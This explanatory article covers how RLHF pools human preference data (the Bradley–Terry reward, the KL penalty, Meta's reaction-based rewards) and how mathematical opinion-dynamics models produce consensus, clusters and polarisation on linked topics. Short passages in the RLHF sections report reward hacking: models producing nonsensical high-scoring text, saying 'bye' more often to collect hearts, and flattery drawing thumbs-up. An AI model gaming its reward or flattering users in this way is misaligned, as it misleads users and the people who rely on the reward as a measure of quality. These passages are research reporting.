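# Polarisation and belief clusters in pooled human feedback for AI training

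## How human feedback is pooled to train AI, and what a cluster of preference is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models to produce answers that score well on a reward learned from human judgements. In its most common form, a company shows people two answers to the same request, asks which is better, and uses many thousands of these choices to adjust the model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the present method to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. Developers have since used it on most well-known chatbots.

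The judgements come from many people, and developers usually pool them, treating different people's choices as draws from one common source. Pooling does little harm when people want the same thing and differ only through slips of attention. It is more doubtful when people belong to opposed camps, and more doubtful still when the same people end up on the same side on one topic after another. Two fields that rarely overlap, the engineering of AI models and the mathematics of how opinions spread, bear on whether real feedback divides this way, where the division comes from and what training does with it.

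### From comparisons to a reward

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then fine-tunes it on good answers written by people. After that, the developer trains it on comparisons, in which people choose between two answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives a practical reason for this step, which is that people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. The people who choose are either labellers, whom a developer pays or recruits to judge answers, or users, who judge them in ordinary use.

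Liu and his co-authors give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of several models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. Training uses only the request, the chosen answer and the rejected one. Labellers can often also record how much better one answer is, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes five-point and eight-point scales for this. Developers have commonly reduced these ratings to a plain choice before fitting a model to them, which discards the strength of the preference.

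The next step is to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a number. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Here x is the request, A and B are the two answers, P is a probability and exp is the exponential function. The terms r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the rewards of the two answers to request x, and the difference in the square brackets is the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives each answer a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A reward of 5 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other rewards.

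In practice, the reward model is a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number. The developer then fits this model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, by maximising the average of log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer) over all records.

Mathematically, pooling means that the reward r(x, y) depends only on the request x and the answer y, not on the person who made the choice. Casper and colleagues, who cite agreement rates between 63% and 77% from earlier work, observe that the standard set-up treats feedback as coming from one human with some random noise added. They consider this a basic error in describing a diverse society. "Noise" is still a fair description of a labeller picking the wrong president in the South African example, but a poor one of two people wanting different answers to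 a question about abortion.

An experiment at Meta shows how hard it is to tell noise from steady differences in taste once votes are pooled. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three annotators independently judged which of two answers was more engaging. The team then fitted reward models to three versions of the data: only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, all the votes, and one randomly chosen vote per pair. On test pairs with unanimous votes, each version reached about 71% accuracy, against 67% for a baseline without this training. On test pairs with a single random vote, accuracy hardly changed from 59%. The team concluded that single votes are too noisy to serve as a test. However, steady differences in taste between annotators could produce much the same figures, because a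 test on unanimous pairs leaves out the pairs on which people disagree. Deciding between these explanations would require tracking each annotator's votes across pairs, which the comparison did not do.

### Training against the reward

With a reward model in hand, the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well. The objective is to choose the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

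The model π assigns a probability π(y|x) to each answer y to a request x. E is the average over requests and π's answers to them, and r is now the fitted reward. Training starts from the reference model, π_ref. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the same requests and answers. It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as π moves away from π_ref. The temperature β is the weight on this penalty. The smaller β is, the further training can move the model from π_ref towards the answers with the highest reward.

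The penalty is there because reward models are imperfect. Casper and his co-authors report that without it, language models often learn to produce nonsensical text that scores well. The penalty also matters for studying divided opinion, because it makes the finished model reflect its starting point as well as people's judgements. How strongly it does so depends on details such as the choice of reference model. Nie and colleagues use a moving average of the initial and intermediate versions, which follows the model as it trains and so should limit its total movement less than a fixed reference would.

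### Reactions from ordinary users

Chatbot companies also collect judgements from the public, through thumbs up and down or by occasionally showing two answers side by side. According to Lambert, some companies train on these judgements, while others use them only to compare models. Meta has published an unusually full account of training on them.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that labellers who follow a company's written guidelines may not want what users want. They instead used the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one, but the team raised the share to 10% in its training set of 1 million examples. Each example consisted of up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest request, the answer, and a 1 or a 0 for whether a heart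 followed. The reward model estimates the probability that an answer will receive a heart. It therefore classifies single answers, whereas the Bradley–Terry model compares pairs. In a side experiment on public data, training on single answers lowered accuracy at predicting which of two answers people preferred by only about 3%, so the difference in format seems to matter little.

The team combined this reward with two others, for helpfulness and safety, and kept a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In a live test with at least a million requests per version, a small weight on the Love reward raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The average helpfulness score fell from 1.53 to 1.46 with the small weight and to 1.28 with the larger one. The model with the larger weight also said "bye" in 2.8% of its answers, up from 0.72%, apparently because users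 tend to send hearts at the end of a conversation.

The examples don't identify the user, so the reward model can distinguish kinds of people only by what they typed. The hearts came disproportionately from companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so people who use the chatbot for those purposes are overrepresented in the signal. The zeros are also ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a recorded reaction, such as copying an answer, as the joint result of liking the answer and bothering to act. On that account, someone who liked an answer but didn't react leaves the same record as someone who hated it. If one camp presses buttons more readily than another, the records will overrepresent its preferences even when the camps are equal in size.

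In later work at Meta, Nie's team found that models predicting user reactions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, partly because users often give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The team used labellers' comparisons as the main reward. It used predictions of whether users would continue the chat or give a thumbs up only as extra scores when selecting answers to train on, so users' reactions still entered the pool but had less influence on the result.

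### Variety, polarisation and clusters

Opinions vary whenever people differ, as when labellers' preferred answer lengths range from one line to two pages. Polarisation is a narrower term for opinion that splits into two opposed groups with few people between them. A preference cluster is a set of people whose judgements across several questions are more like one another's than like other people's. A population can contain five clusters without being polarised. It can also be polarised on a single question without containing any clusters, since a cluster requires similar judgements across several questions.

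Suppose 100 people judge two pairs of answers, one about immigration and one about gun law, and each pair splits them 50 to 50. If the two splits are independent, about 25 people will choose each of the four combinations of answers. If the splits coincide, 50 people will choose one combination and the other 50 will choose the opposite one. Each pair's tally is the same in both cases, so an analyst can distinguish them only with records of who made each choice. The standard way of fitting a reward model does not use that information.

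When the splits coincide, the topics are linked, meaning that a person's opinion on one predicts their opinion on the other and may also affect it. For example, someone may favour a carbon tax because they believe that human activity warms the climate, so changing that belief could change their view of the tax. But opinions on gun law and climate may predict each other merely because both correlate with party loyalty, in which case persuading someone on the first may not change their opinion on the second.

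"Stable" also has two senses. A cluster in data is stable if it recurs when the same people answer again. This needs checking because a clustering algorithm will find groups in almost any set of answers, and because preferences can change. *Lecture 8*, from the website of Lambert's textbook, warns that they drift during and after labelling and depend on context and framing. A state in a mathematical model is stable if the model returns to it after a small disturbance. Mathematical models of opinion can have several resting points, and *PACIFIER* (2026), on reducing polarisation in networks, mentions families of models that can settle into multiple clusters. Proving that such a state is stable does not show that a labeller will make the same choices next month; checking that requires a second round of questions.

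### Where division can appear

Division can appear among people, in the feedback records, in the learned reward and between finished models, and evidence of it in one place does not establish it in another. People may disagree even when the records show agreement, and developers sometimes arrange this on purpose. In work on pictures that a chatbot offers without being asked, for example, Nie's team kept only examples on which several reviewers largely agreed. Tired or careless labellers can also produce conflicting records when they don't really disagree. Outsiders can seldom check whether the records reflect people's actual views. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

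The design of the reward model determines what information from the feedback records can reach the reward. A single reward model gives each answer to a request one score, so it cannot represent the separate views of two camps, although a developer could fit a reward model to each camp. Two companies with different audiences might also each train an AI model that is internally consistent but disagrees with the other company's model. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) addresses this possibility.

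The later calculations use an invented case in which one request has two possible answers, A and B. The reward gap is the reward of A minus the reward of B. It is +2 for 60% of people, who prefer A, and −6 for the other 40%, who prefer B. Each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using their own gap. The developer is equally likely to ask anyone, and records the choice but not the person's group. This population is polarised on the request, but one pair of answers is not enough to tell whether the two groups are preference clusters. The size of a gap describes how reliably a person would choose the same answer if asked repeatedly. Concluding that the second group cares three times as much as the first would require a further assumption.

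The two groups in the case exist before labelling begins, and this is usually true in practice. Labellers generally work separately, each choosing among answers to a request without learning what the others chose. A user who sends a heart does so in a private chat. Labellers may still resemble one another because they follow the same instructions or because of how a company selected them. Casper and his co-authors note that OpenAI's published procedure favoured people who agreed with its researchers. Neither of these involves labellers influencing one another. A model in which people shift towards or away from one another's opinions therefore describes how their views formed before they started labelling, among family, friends, colleagues and the media. It would describe the labelling itself only if labellers could see one another's votes.

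## How opinions on linked topics settle when influence is positive

The simplest mathematical models of how opinions form assume positive influence, meaning that people move towards the opinions of those they listen to. Since this draws people together, it is not obvious how a population could stay divided, let alone divide along the same line on several topics. The psychologist Robert Abelson raised this problem in 1964, asking "what on earth one must assume" to produce the two-camp divisions that researchers had found in real communities (quoted in Banisch and Olbrich, 2017, *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback*).

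### Repeated averaging

In the DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot described in 1974, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them:

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Here x_i(t) is a number representing person i's opinion in round t, such as −1 for firm opposition or +1 for firm support. (x no longer stands for a request to a chatbot.) The weight w_ij is the share of attention that person i gives to person j, and Σ_j means a sum over everyone in the group, including person i. No weight is negative, and the weights each person gives add up to 1.

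Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, trace the idea to the social psychologist John French, who wanted to measure a person's power over a group's final opinion. In one of their examples, three people stand in a line. Each person listens only to their immediate neighbours and gives their own opinion the same weight as each opinion they hear. The group settles on a single opinion, in which the middle person's initial opinion has a weight of 3/7 and the other two people's have 2/7 each.

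Whether a group reaches consensus depends on who listens to whom, not on the exact weights. If everyone gives some weight to their own opinion, opinions always settle. They reach a single value from any starting opinions if and only if at least one person's opinion reaches everyone else, directly or through intermediaries. If people give no weight to their own opinions, opinions may never settle. For example, two people who start at +1 and −1 and adopt each other's opinion at every step will swap values forever.

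So in this model, lasting disagreement requires separate sources of opinion that don't influence each other. If one person stays at −1, another stays at +1, and a third gives equal weight to both and to their own opinion, the third person ends at 0. The group then has a spread of opinion with someone in the middle.

### Attachment to a first opinion

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen changed the model so that people never entirely let go of the opinion they started with:

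x_i(t+1) = λ_i Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + (1 − λ_i) x_i(0)

Here λ_i, between 0 and 1, is person i's openness to influence, and x_i(0) is their first opinion. If λ_i = 1 for everyone, this is the DeGroot model again. Someone with λ_i = 0 never changes their mind. Parsegov, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2015), in *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, interpret a person's attachment to their first opinion as the continuing effect of the circumstances that formed it.

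They prove that opinions settle at values determined by the first opinions if everyone either has some attachment to their own first opinion (λ_i below 1) or hears, directly or through others, from someone who does. Any people who meet neither condition follow the DeGroot model among themselves, and their opinions settle only under that model's conditions.

People usually compromise without reaching consensus. On a single topic, nobody can end up outside the range of initial opinions, so the model mostly preserves disagreement in a milder form. Banisch and Olbrich note that it can still produce two peaks of opinion if people's openness depends on where they started. Other researchers have added an AI that is retrained on the group's opinions, which makes it one more participant.

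### Several topics at once

Parsegov and his co-authors extended the Friedkin–Johnsen model to linked topics:

x_i(t+1) = λ_i Σ_j w_ij C x_j(t) + (1 − λ_i) x_i(0)

Now x_i(t) is a list of opinions, one for each topic, and C is the logic matrix. The entry in row p and column q of C is the weight of a person's opinion on topic q in forming their opinion on topic p. In each round, a person averages the opinions they hear on each topic, uses C to adjust each average based on the others, and mixes the results with their initial opinions. The original example has two topics, fish as a food and salmon in particular. Someone who learns that fish contain toxic chemicals will probably think less of salmon too, even if nobody has mentioned salmon.

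Opinions settle whenever ρ(ΛW) · ρ(C) is below 1. W is the table of weights w_ij, and ΛW is W with each person's row multiplied by their λ_i. The spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value among a table's eigenvalues, and it measures how fast numbers grow or shrink in the long run when the table is applied repeatedly. If C has no negative entries and each of its rows adds up to 1, ρ(C) equals 1 and the condition is the same as for a single topic.

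An example with two people shows how the logic matrix affects opinions. They start at +1 and −1 on topic 1, and both start at 0 on topic 2. Each has λ = 0.5 and puts weight 0.8 on their own opinion and 0.2 on the other person's. In the logic matrix, opinions on topic 1 depend only on topic 1, while opinions on topic 2 depend equally on both topics.

In the first round, the first person's average on topic 1 is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Mixing this equally with their first opinion gives 0.8. On topic 2 the average is 0, but combining it in equal parts with the 0.6 from topic 1 gives 0.3. Mixing that equally with their first opinion of 0 gives 0.15. The second person's numbers are the same with a minus sign.

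| Round | Topic 1 | Topic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ±1 | 0 |
| 1 | ±0.80 | ±0.15 |
| 2 | ±0.74 | ±0.14 |
| 3 | ±0.72 | ±0.13 |
| End | ±0.71 | ±0.13 |

In the end state, the first person holds opinion a on topic 1 and opinion b on topic 2. Averaging with someone who holds the opposite opinions multiplies both by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. On topic 1, a = 0.5 × 0.6a + 0.5, so a = 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. On topic 2, b = 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.6a + 0.5 × 0.6b), so b = 0.15a/0.85, or about 0.13.

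The two people end up disagreeing on topic 2, where they started with the same opinion, even though each moved towards the other throughout. The split lasts because they remain attached to their initial opinions on topic 1. With λ = 1, their opinions on topic 2 would move apart to ±0.3, then converge again as they came to agree on topic 1. With λ = 0, neither would move from 0 on topic 2. The lasting split is widest, at about ±0.14, when λ is near 0.65.

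If 50 people started like the first person and 50 like the second, with the same total weight inside and between the groups, both topics would end up dividing the 100 people along the same line, which could form a pair of preference clusters. The split on topic 2 might be hard to see in feedback, however. If each person's reward gap equalled their opinion, someone from the first group would choose the answer favouring their side 67% of the time on topic 1 but only 53% on topic 2. The scale is arbitrary, and if the reward gap were ten times the opinion, the topic 2 figure would be 78%.

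The sign of a topic link determines which opinions go together. If topic 2 depended on topic 1 with weight −0.5, the split on topic 2 would be just as large, but the person in favour on topic 1 would be against on topic 2. A negative weight between the two people, by contrast, would push them further apart on both topics.

### When topic links bring people together or keep them apart

A positive link between topics can leave people further apart. Parsegov and colleagues took the weights of a four-person network from a laboratory experiment and gave the people invented opinions on fish and salmon. One person always rates fish at +75 and salmon at −50. Two others start out mildly liking both. Without a link between the topics, the other three all come to dislike salmon, and the group's final opinions of it span 31 points. With a positive link, their growing liking for fish keeps their opinions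 of salmon above zero, and the span is 62 points.

The immovable person's opinions conflict with the link, because someone who likes fish that much should also like salmon. The other three bring their own opinions on the two topics into line and so move away from that person. When the link was negative, as it might be for vegetarian and all-meat diets, the same opinions fitted it and the spread on the second topic fell to 19 points. The effect of a link therefore depends on how well it fits the opinions people already hold.

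The model also gives everyone the same logic matrix, an assumption that *Consensus and Disagreement of Heterogeneous Belief Systems in Influence Networks* (2018) describes as restrictive. The paper proves that opinions can settle without it on networks where everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, though not necessarily on the same value. Suppose two people agree that their city is growing fast, but one thinks this is a reason to build more housing and the other thinks it is a reason to build less. Their topic links are +0.5 and −0.5, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 as before, and both are completely open to influence (λ = 1), so neither is attached to a first opinion. Both stay at +1 on growth, but on housing the first ends at +0.71 and the second at −0.71.

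Such a group has reached partial consensus, the term *Cooperative opinion dynamics on multiple interdependent topics* (Ahn, Tran and colleagues, 2018) uses for agreement on only some topics. In the paper's illustration, five people agree on one topic, split three to two on a second and split one to four on a third, forming three clusters of people with identical opinions on all three topics. A survey covering only the first topic would find no division. *Continuous-time Opinion Dynamics on Multiple Interdependent Topics* (2018) explains that consensus is harder to predict in this setting because people are adjusting to one another while keeping their own opinions consistent, and these two processes can conflict.

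People also don't all update at the same moment, although these formulas assume they do. Parsegov and his co-authors analysed a version in which one randomly chosen person at a time hears from one other. If the earlier condition for settling holds, and the entries in each row of C are non-negative and add up to 1, each person's opinion averaged over time approaches the same end state as when everyone updates together. The opinions themselves keep fluctuating around it, so some people could answer differently when asked again even though their position in the network hadn't changed.

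### Ignoring distant opinions

In bounded confidence models, people consider only opinions close to their own. *From classical to modern opinion dynamics* (Noorazar, Vixie and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known version, by Hegselmann and Krause. In each round, every person moves to the unweighted average of all opinions within a distance d of their own, including their own.

Suppose six people start at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, with d = 0.35. The lower three and upper three are too far apart to influence each other, so after one round three people are at 0.1 and three at 0.9, where they stay. If a seventh person starts at 0.5, within reach of the people at 0.2 and 0.8, each side drifts inwards, more people come within reach, and after six rounds all seven are at 0.5. Small differences in who is present at the start can therefore determine whether the group forms lasting clusters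 or reaches full agreement. Parsegov and colleagues observe that the clusters are very difficult to predict from a given starting point.

The clusters last because the network of influence has split into separate groups. Opinions then average out within each group, so, as Banisch and Olbrich point out, they always end up more moderate than the initial extremes. Bounded confidence explains why existing differences might survive, but not how moderate people become extreme. *Opinion dynamics*, a recent review by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), therefore discusses bounded confidence under fragmentation and treats polarisation separately.

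### Learning from approval

Banisch and Olbrich propose a mechanism that does make people more extreme, without hostility between camps and without anyone ignoring distant opinions. There are two possible opinions, +1 and −1. Each person i keeps a running value for each, Q_i(+1) and Q_i(−1), which records how well others have received it. At each step, a randomly chosen person expresses an opinion o_i to a randomly chosen neighbour j, who holds opinion o_j. The feedback is f = o_i × o_j, which is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. The speaker then updates the value of the opinion they expressed:

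Q_i(o_i) ← (1 − α) Q_i(o_i) + α f

The arrow means the right-hand side replaces the old value. The learning rate α was 0.05 in the simulations, so one reaction changes the value only slightly. The value of the other opinion does not change. People normally express the opinion with the higher value, but 10% of the time they try the other one. The difference between the two values measures a person's conviction.

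Over many conversations, each value approaches the average feedback for that opinion. Someone with ten neighbours, seven of whom hold +1, will value +1 at about 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and −1 at about −0.4, and so favour +1. Apart from occasional runs of chance, a group can therefore keep its opinion if each member has more than half of their ties inside the group. Banisch and Olbrich express this condition in terms of cohesive subgroups and show that such groups are sufficient for two stable camps, even when ties connect them. Under DeGroot averaging, any ties that let opinions pass between the camps in both directions would eventually bring them together.

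In one simulation, 100 people occupied random points on a square, and any two closer than 0.175 of its side were linked, which gave a single connected network. At first, about half favoured each opinion, with no geographical pattern. Conviction fell in the early steps because people met approval and disapproval about equally often. By step 2,500 the map had separated into regions of like-minded people, and by step 5,000 conviction was growing inside some of them. People at the borders remained less sure, and some changed sides later.

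The model covers only one topic. If people in the same network formed opinions on several topics, each community could settle on its own view of each one, and every topic that divided two communities would put the same people on opposite sides. Approval within communities could therefore link opinions on logically unrelated topics, much as party loyalty can.

### Simulations of correlated topics

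Ojer, Starnini and Pastor-Satorras (2025), in *Social Network Heterogeneity Promotes Depolarization of Multidimensional Correlated Opinions*, studied how strong social influence must be to overcome an existing division. In their model, people hold opinions on several topics and are pulled both towards their neighbours' opinions and back towards their own initial ones. The population starts evenly split between opposite positions. When opinions are fully correlated, each person holds one of only two sets of opinions, such as support or opposition on every topic. When they are uncorrelated, people are spread evenly over opposite positions in all directions.

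If everyone interacts with everyone, camps with correlated opinions begin to converge once the influence of others is stronger than people's attachment to their first opinions, however many topics there are. Agreement then grows gradually as influence strengthens. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, it reaches 0.6 when influence is 1.25 times as strong as attachment and 0.87 when influence is twice as strong. If opinions are uncorrelated and there are fewer than five topics, the change to consensus is abrupt.

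These results are hard to apply to people because the model fixes the overall strength of each person's opinions, so nobody can become indifferent. Two camps that start at (+, +) and (−, −) can't compromise by becoming neutral on both topics. They can only converge on a mixed combination such as (+, −), which neither held at first.

The same team found that a few very well-connected people make consensus much easier to reach on large networks, but much harder if those people all start with the same opinion. The first effect probably arises partly because the model adds up the influence of a person's contacts instead of averaging it, so well-connected people are influenced more than others.

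In *MTOS*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the equations with conversations between language models. They gave 50 agents an age, a gender, an education, a personality and opinions from −2 to +2, and ran each agent on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5. Over 30 rounds, the agents chose neighbours to talk to, discussed a topic and revised their opinions using a memory of earlier conversations. The researchers compared a main topic on its own with the same topic paired with a second one that was strongly or weakly aligned, strongly or weakly opposed, or unrelated.

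A strongly aligned second topic strengthened echo chambers, and a weakly aligned one had a milder effect. Opposed topics weakened them, as did unrelated topics, which the researchers attribute to divided attention. But their echo chamber index measures how similar neighbours' opinions are, from 0 if all neighbours are at opposite ends of the scale to 1 if they are identical, so a population in complete agreement gets the highest score. The variance of opinion, which can be at most 4, fell by between 1.13 and 2.16 in all six versions of the simulation that were compared using unrelated topics, so the agents were converging. The finding is better read as evidence that aligned topics speed up local agreement than as evidence that they create opposed camps.

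The way agents chose partners may also have affected the results. In one version, they talked only to neighbours whose average opinion across topics was close to theirs. An agent at +2 and −2 on two topics has the same average as one at −2 and +2, so this rule can pair agents who disagree on both. Agents are most likely to hold such opposite scores when the topics are opposed, which could by itself weaken echo chambers. The researchers report the same broad pattern when the language model chose the partners, so the rule can't fully explain the results.

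### What simulated agents can show about people

Banisch and Olbrich's simulation shows that its assumptions are enough to produce two camps on a connected network, and this would be true even if no real community worked that way. The simulation can't show that people follow the assumed rules, or how much of an observed division those rules account for.

Agents built on language models replace a simple rule with something closer to human conversation, but it is much harder to see why they reach consensus than it is with an equation. All 50 agents in Zuo's simulation also ran on the same model, so they may have shared a readiness to agree that 50 people would not. The team lists making the agents more neutral and more diverse as future work. It compared its results with those of another simulation, not with records of how people's opinions changed, so its claim to greater realism remains untested.

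Parsegov and colleagues suggest learning about people more directly by estimating the logic matrix from an experiment. Participants would record their opinions on several topics, discuss them over a known network and record them again. The researcher would then find the matrix that best fits the changes, given separate estimates of the weights and of each person's openness. They have tried this only on artificial data so far. From slightly altered final opinions, they recovered matrix entries of 0.76 and 0.24 for the first topic, where the true values were 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.30 and 0.70 for the second, which were almost exactly right. A single round of feedback from labellers could not support such an estimate because it records no changes of opinion.

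## What negative influence does to opinions on linked topics

In the models described so far, another person's opinion either attracts someone or has no effect on them. In politics, people sometimes seem to react against an opinion because of who holds it, as when a voter likes a policy less after learning that the other party supports it. Models of signed influence represent this with negative weights between some people. This could explain how people who start with similar opinions on a topic end up on opposite sides of it, which averaging on a single topic cannot explain.

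### Allies, opponents and structural balance

A signed network marks each tie between people as positive or negative. Suppose Ana and Ben are allies, Carl and Dina are allies, and everyone in one pair dislikes everyone in the other. This network is structurally balanced because it splits into two camps, with only positive ties within each camp and only negative ties between them. A network with no negative ties also counts as balanced, with everyone in one camp.

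If feelings are mutual, a network can be tested for balance without knowing who belongs to which camp. The network is balanced if multiplying the signs of the ties around each closed loop always gives a positive product. The loop connecting Ana, Ben and Carl has one positive tie and two negative ones, so its product is positive. If Ana and Carl became friends, the loop would have two positive ties and one negative one, making its product negative. Ben would then dislike a friend of his friend, and no division into two camps would fit all the ties.

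### Two kinds of negative influence

"Moving away from someone" can mean two different things. Under the opposing rule, which the control theorist Claudio Altafini introduced, people move towards the opposite of a disliked person's opinion:

dx_i/dt = Σ_j |a_ij| (s_ij x_j − x_i)

Under the repelling rule, they move away from the opinion itself:

dx_i/dt = Σ_j a_ij (x_j − x_i)

Here dx_i/dt is the rate at which person i's opinion changes, a_ij is the strength of person j's influence on them (negative if i dislikes j), and s_ij is the sign of a_ij (+1 or −1). The two rules are identical for positive ties but can move opinions in opposite directions for negative ones. If Ana is at +0.5 and dislikes someone at −0.1, the opposing rule moves her towards +0.1, making her more moderate and bringing her closer to her opponent, while the repelling rule pushes her above +0.5. If both people are at +0.6,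 the opposing rule moves Ana towards −0.6, while the repelling rule leaves her where she is.

The two rules differ more over many rounds. Suppose two opponents start at +0.5 and +0.3. Under the opposing rule, each gives their own opinion a weight of 0.8 and the other's a weight of −0.2. The gap between them stays at 0.2, but their average shrinks by 40% a round, so two people who both started in favour end on opposite sides, at +0.1 and −0.1. Under the repelling rule, the weights must add up to 1, so each person's own weight is 1.2. The average then stays at 0.4, but the gap grows by 40% a round. After ten rounds, the two are at about +3.3 and −2.5, and they keep moving apart without limit.

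People with a repelling tie between them can still come to agree. If two opponents have a mutual friend, and their ties to that friend are more than twice as strong as their hostility, all three converge on a single opinion. Under the opposing rule, all three opinions drift to zero, however weak the hostility is. In *Signed DeGroot–Friedkin Dynamics with Interdependent Topics*, Luan, Razaq and colleagues (2026) describe the repelling rule as more general but harder to analyse, because it can be unstable and may not lead to consensus even when it is stable.

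One way to prevent opinions from running away is to cap the repulsion. Boyce, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *Opinion dynamics modelling*, combine an attraction that grows in proportion to the distance between two opinions with a repulsion that levels off. Reducing their equation to two people who both attract and repel each other, with the gap between their opinions as g, gives

dg/dt = −(g − tanh(αg))

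The function tanh rises from 0 and flattens out at 1, and α measures how controversial the topic is. If α is 1 or less, the gap between the two opinions closes. If α is 2, the gap settles at about 0.96, whether the opinions start very close together or very far apart. In simulations with 100 people, low values of α produced consensus, while higher values produced polarisation, several clusters or a wide scatter, depending on the network. The team's test for polarisation requires only one wide gap in the range of opinions, so a positive result doesn't show that there were two camps of similar size.

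The opposing rule also depends on which value counts as zero. On a scale from 1 to 7, the opposite of 6 is 2 only if 4 is neutral. The reward of a single answer has no meaningful opposite because, unlike a reward gap, it has no natural zero.

### Why balanced networks end in opposite camps

Altafini's main result covers the opposing rule on a network with fixed ties where everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly. If the network is balanced and has two camps, the camps end up with opinions of equal size and opposite sign, unless the starting opinions cancel out. If it is unbalanced, every opinion goes to zero. Proskurnikov, Matveev and Cao (2015), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks with Hostile Camps*, extend part of this result to networks where friends can become enemies and enemies friends. They prove that opinions still converge to a common size, which may be zero,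 as long as everyone remains able to influence everyone else, at least indirectly.

The balanced case follows from the DeGroot model by flipping signs. Define y_i as x_i for everyone in Ana's camp and −x_i for everyone in Carl's. When someone's x moves towards the opposite of an opponent's x, their y moves towards that opponent's y, so every tie between y values is positive. The y values then reach consensus, and flipping the signs back gives the two camps opposite opinions.

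Suppose Ana, Ben, Carl and Dina start at 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and each gives a weight of 1/4 to their own opinion, their ally's opinion and the opposite of each opponent's opinion. For Ana and Ben, who are allies, the values to average are 0.6, 0.4, −0.2 and 0, so both end at +0.2. Carl and Dina end at −0.2. Carl has changed sides, although nobody in the group argued against his original view.

Opinions in an unbalanced network all go to zero. Once opinions have stopped changing, the person whose opinion is furthest from zero holds an average of their allies' opinions and the opposites of their opponents' opinions. None of these is further from zero than their own, so all of them must equal it. The same then applies to each of those allies and opponents, and so on through the network. Everyone therefore agrees exactly with their allies and holds the exact opposite of their opponents' opinions,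 which is possible only if the network is balanced or every opinion is zero.

The decline can be slow. If Ana and Carl are friends and the camps start at +1 and −1, then after ten rounds Ana is at +0.09, Ben at +0.14, Carl at −0.09 and Dina at −0.14. Someone who surveyed the group during the decline would still find two camps.

When people stay attached to their first opinions, those opinions do not decline to zero. *Friedkin-Johnsen Model for Opinion Dynamics on Signed Graphs* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studies a model in which people repeatedly average their first opinion, their friends' current opinions and the opposites of their opponents' current opinions. Four people start at +1 and −1. If Ana and Carl are friends across the divide, those two end at +0.45 and −0.45, and the other two end at +0.64 and −0.64. Without that friendship, all four stay where they started.

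Zhou and colleagues also show how a distant person's first opinion affects someone through a chain of relationships. Their result can be described with an imaginary walker who starts from Ben and moves along randomly chosen ties, with some chance of stopping at each person. The weight of Dina's first opinion in Ben's final one is the probability that the walker stops at Dina after crossing an even number of hostile ties, minus the probability of stopping there after an odd number. A chain with two hostile ties therefore adds to Dina's weight, just as a chain of friendly ties would.

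### The two-person example with a negative weight

The two people in the earlier example started at ±1 on topic 1 and at 0 on topic 2. Each had an openness of 0.5 and put a weight of 0.2 on the other's opinion. Suppose they now dislike each other, so the weight is −0.2 and the opposing rule applies.

With the negative weight, the first person's average on topic 1 is 0.8 × 1 + (−0.2) × (−1) = 1, so that person stays at +1. Opinions on topic 2 depend equally on both topics, so the first person's final opinion there, b, satisfies b = 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × b), which gives b = 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33. With the positive weight, the two people ended at ±0.71 on topic 1 and ±0.13 on topic 2, so the negative weight widens the split by 40% on topic 1 and more than doubles it on topic 2.

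The table adds two cases, one where the two people ignore each other and one where they follow the repelling rule. The last column shows a different starting point, with them at +1 and +0.5 on topic 1.

| Influence | Own weight, other's weight | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 1 if they start at +1 and +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.8, 0.2 | ±0.71 | ±0.13 | 0.93 and 0.57 |
| None | 1, 0 | ±1 | ±0.33 | 1 and 0.5 |
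| Opposing | 0.8, −0.2 | ±1 | ±0.33 | 0.79 and 0.29 |
| Repelling | 1.2, −0.2 | ±1.67 | ±0.90 | 1.17 and 0.33 |

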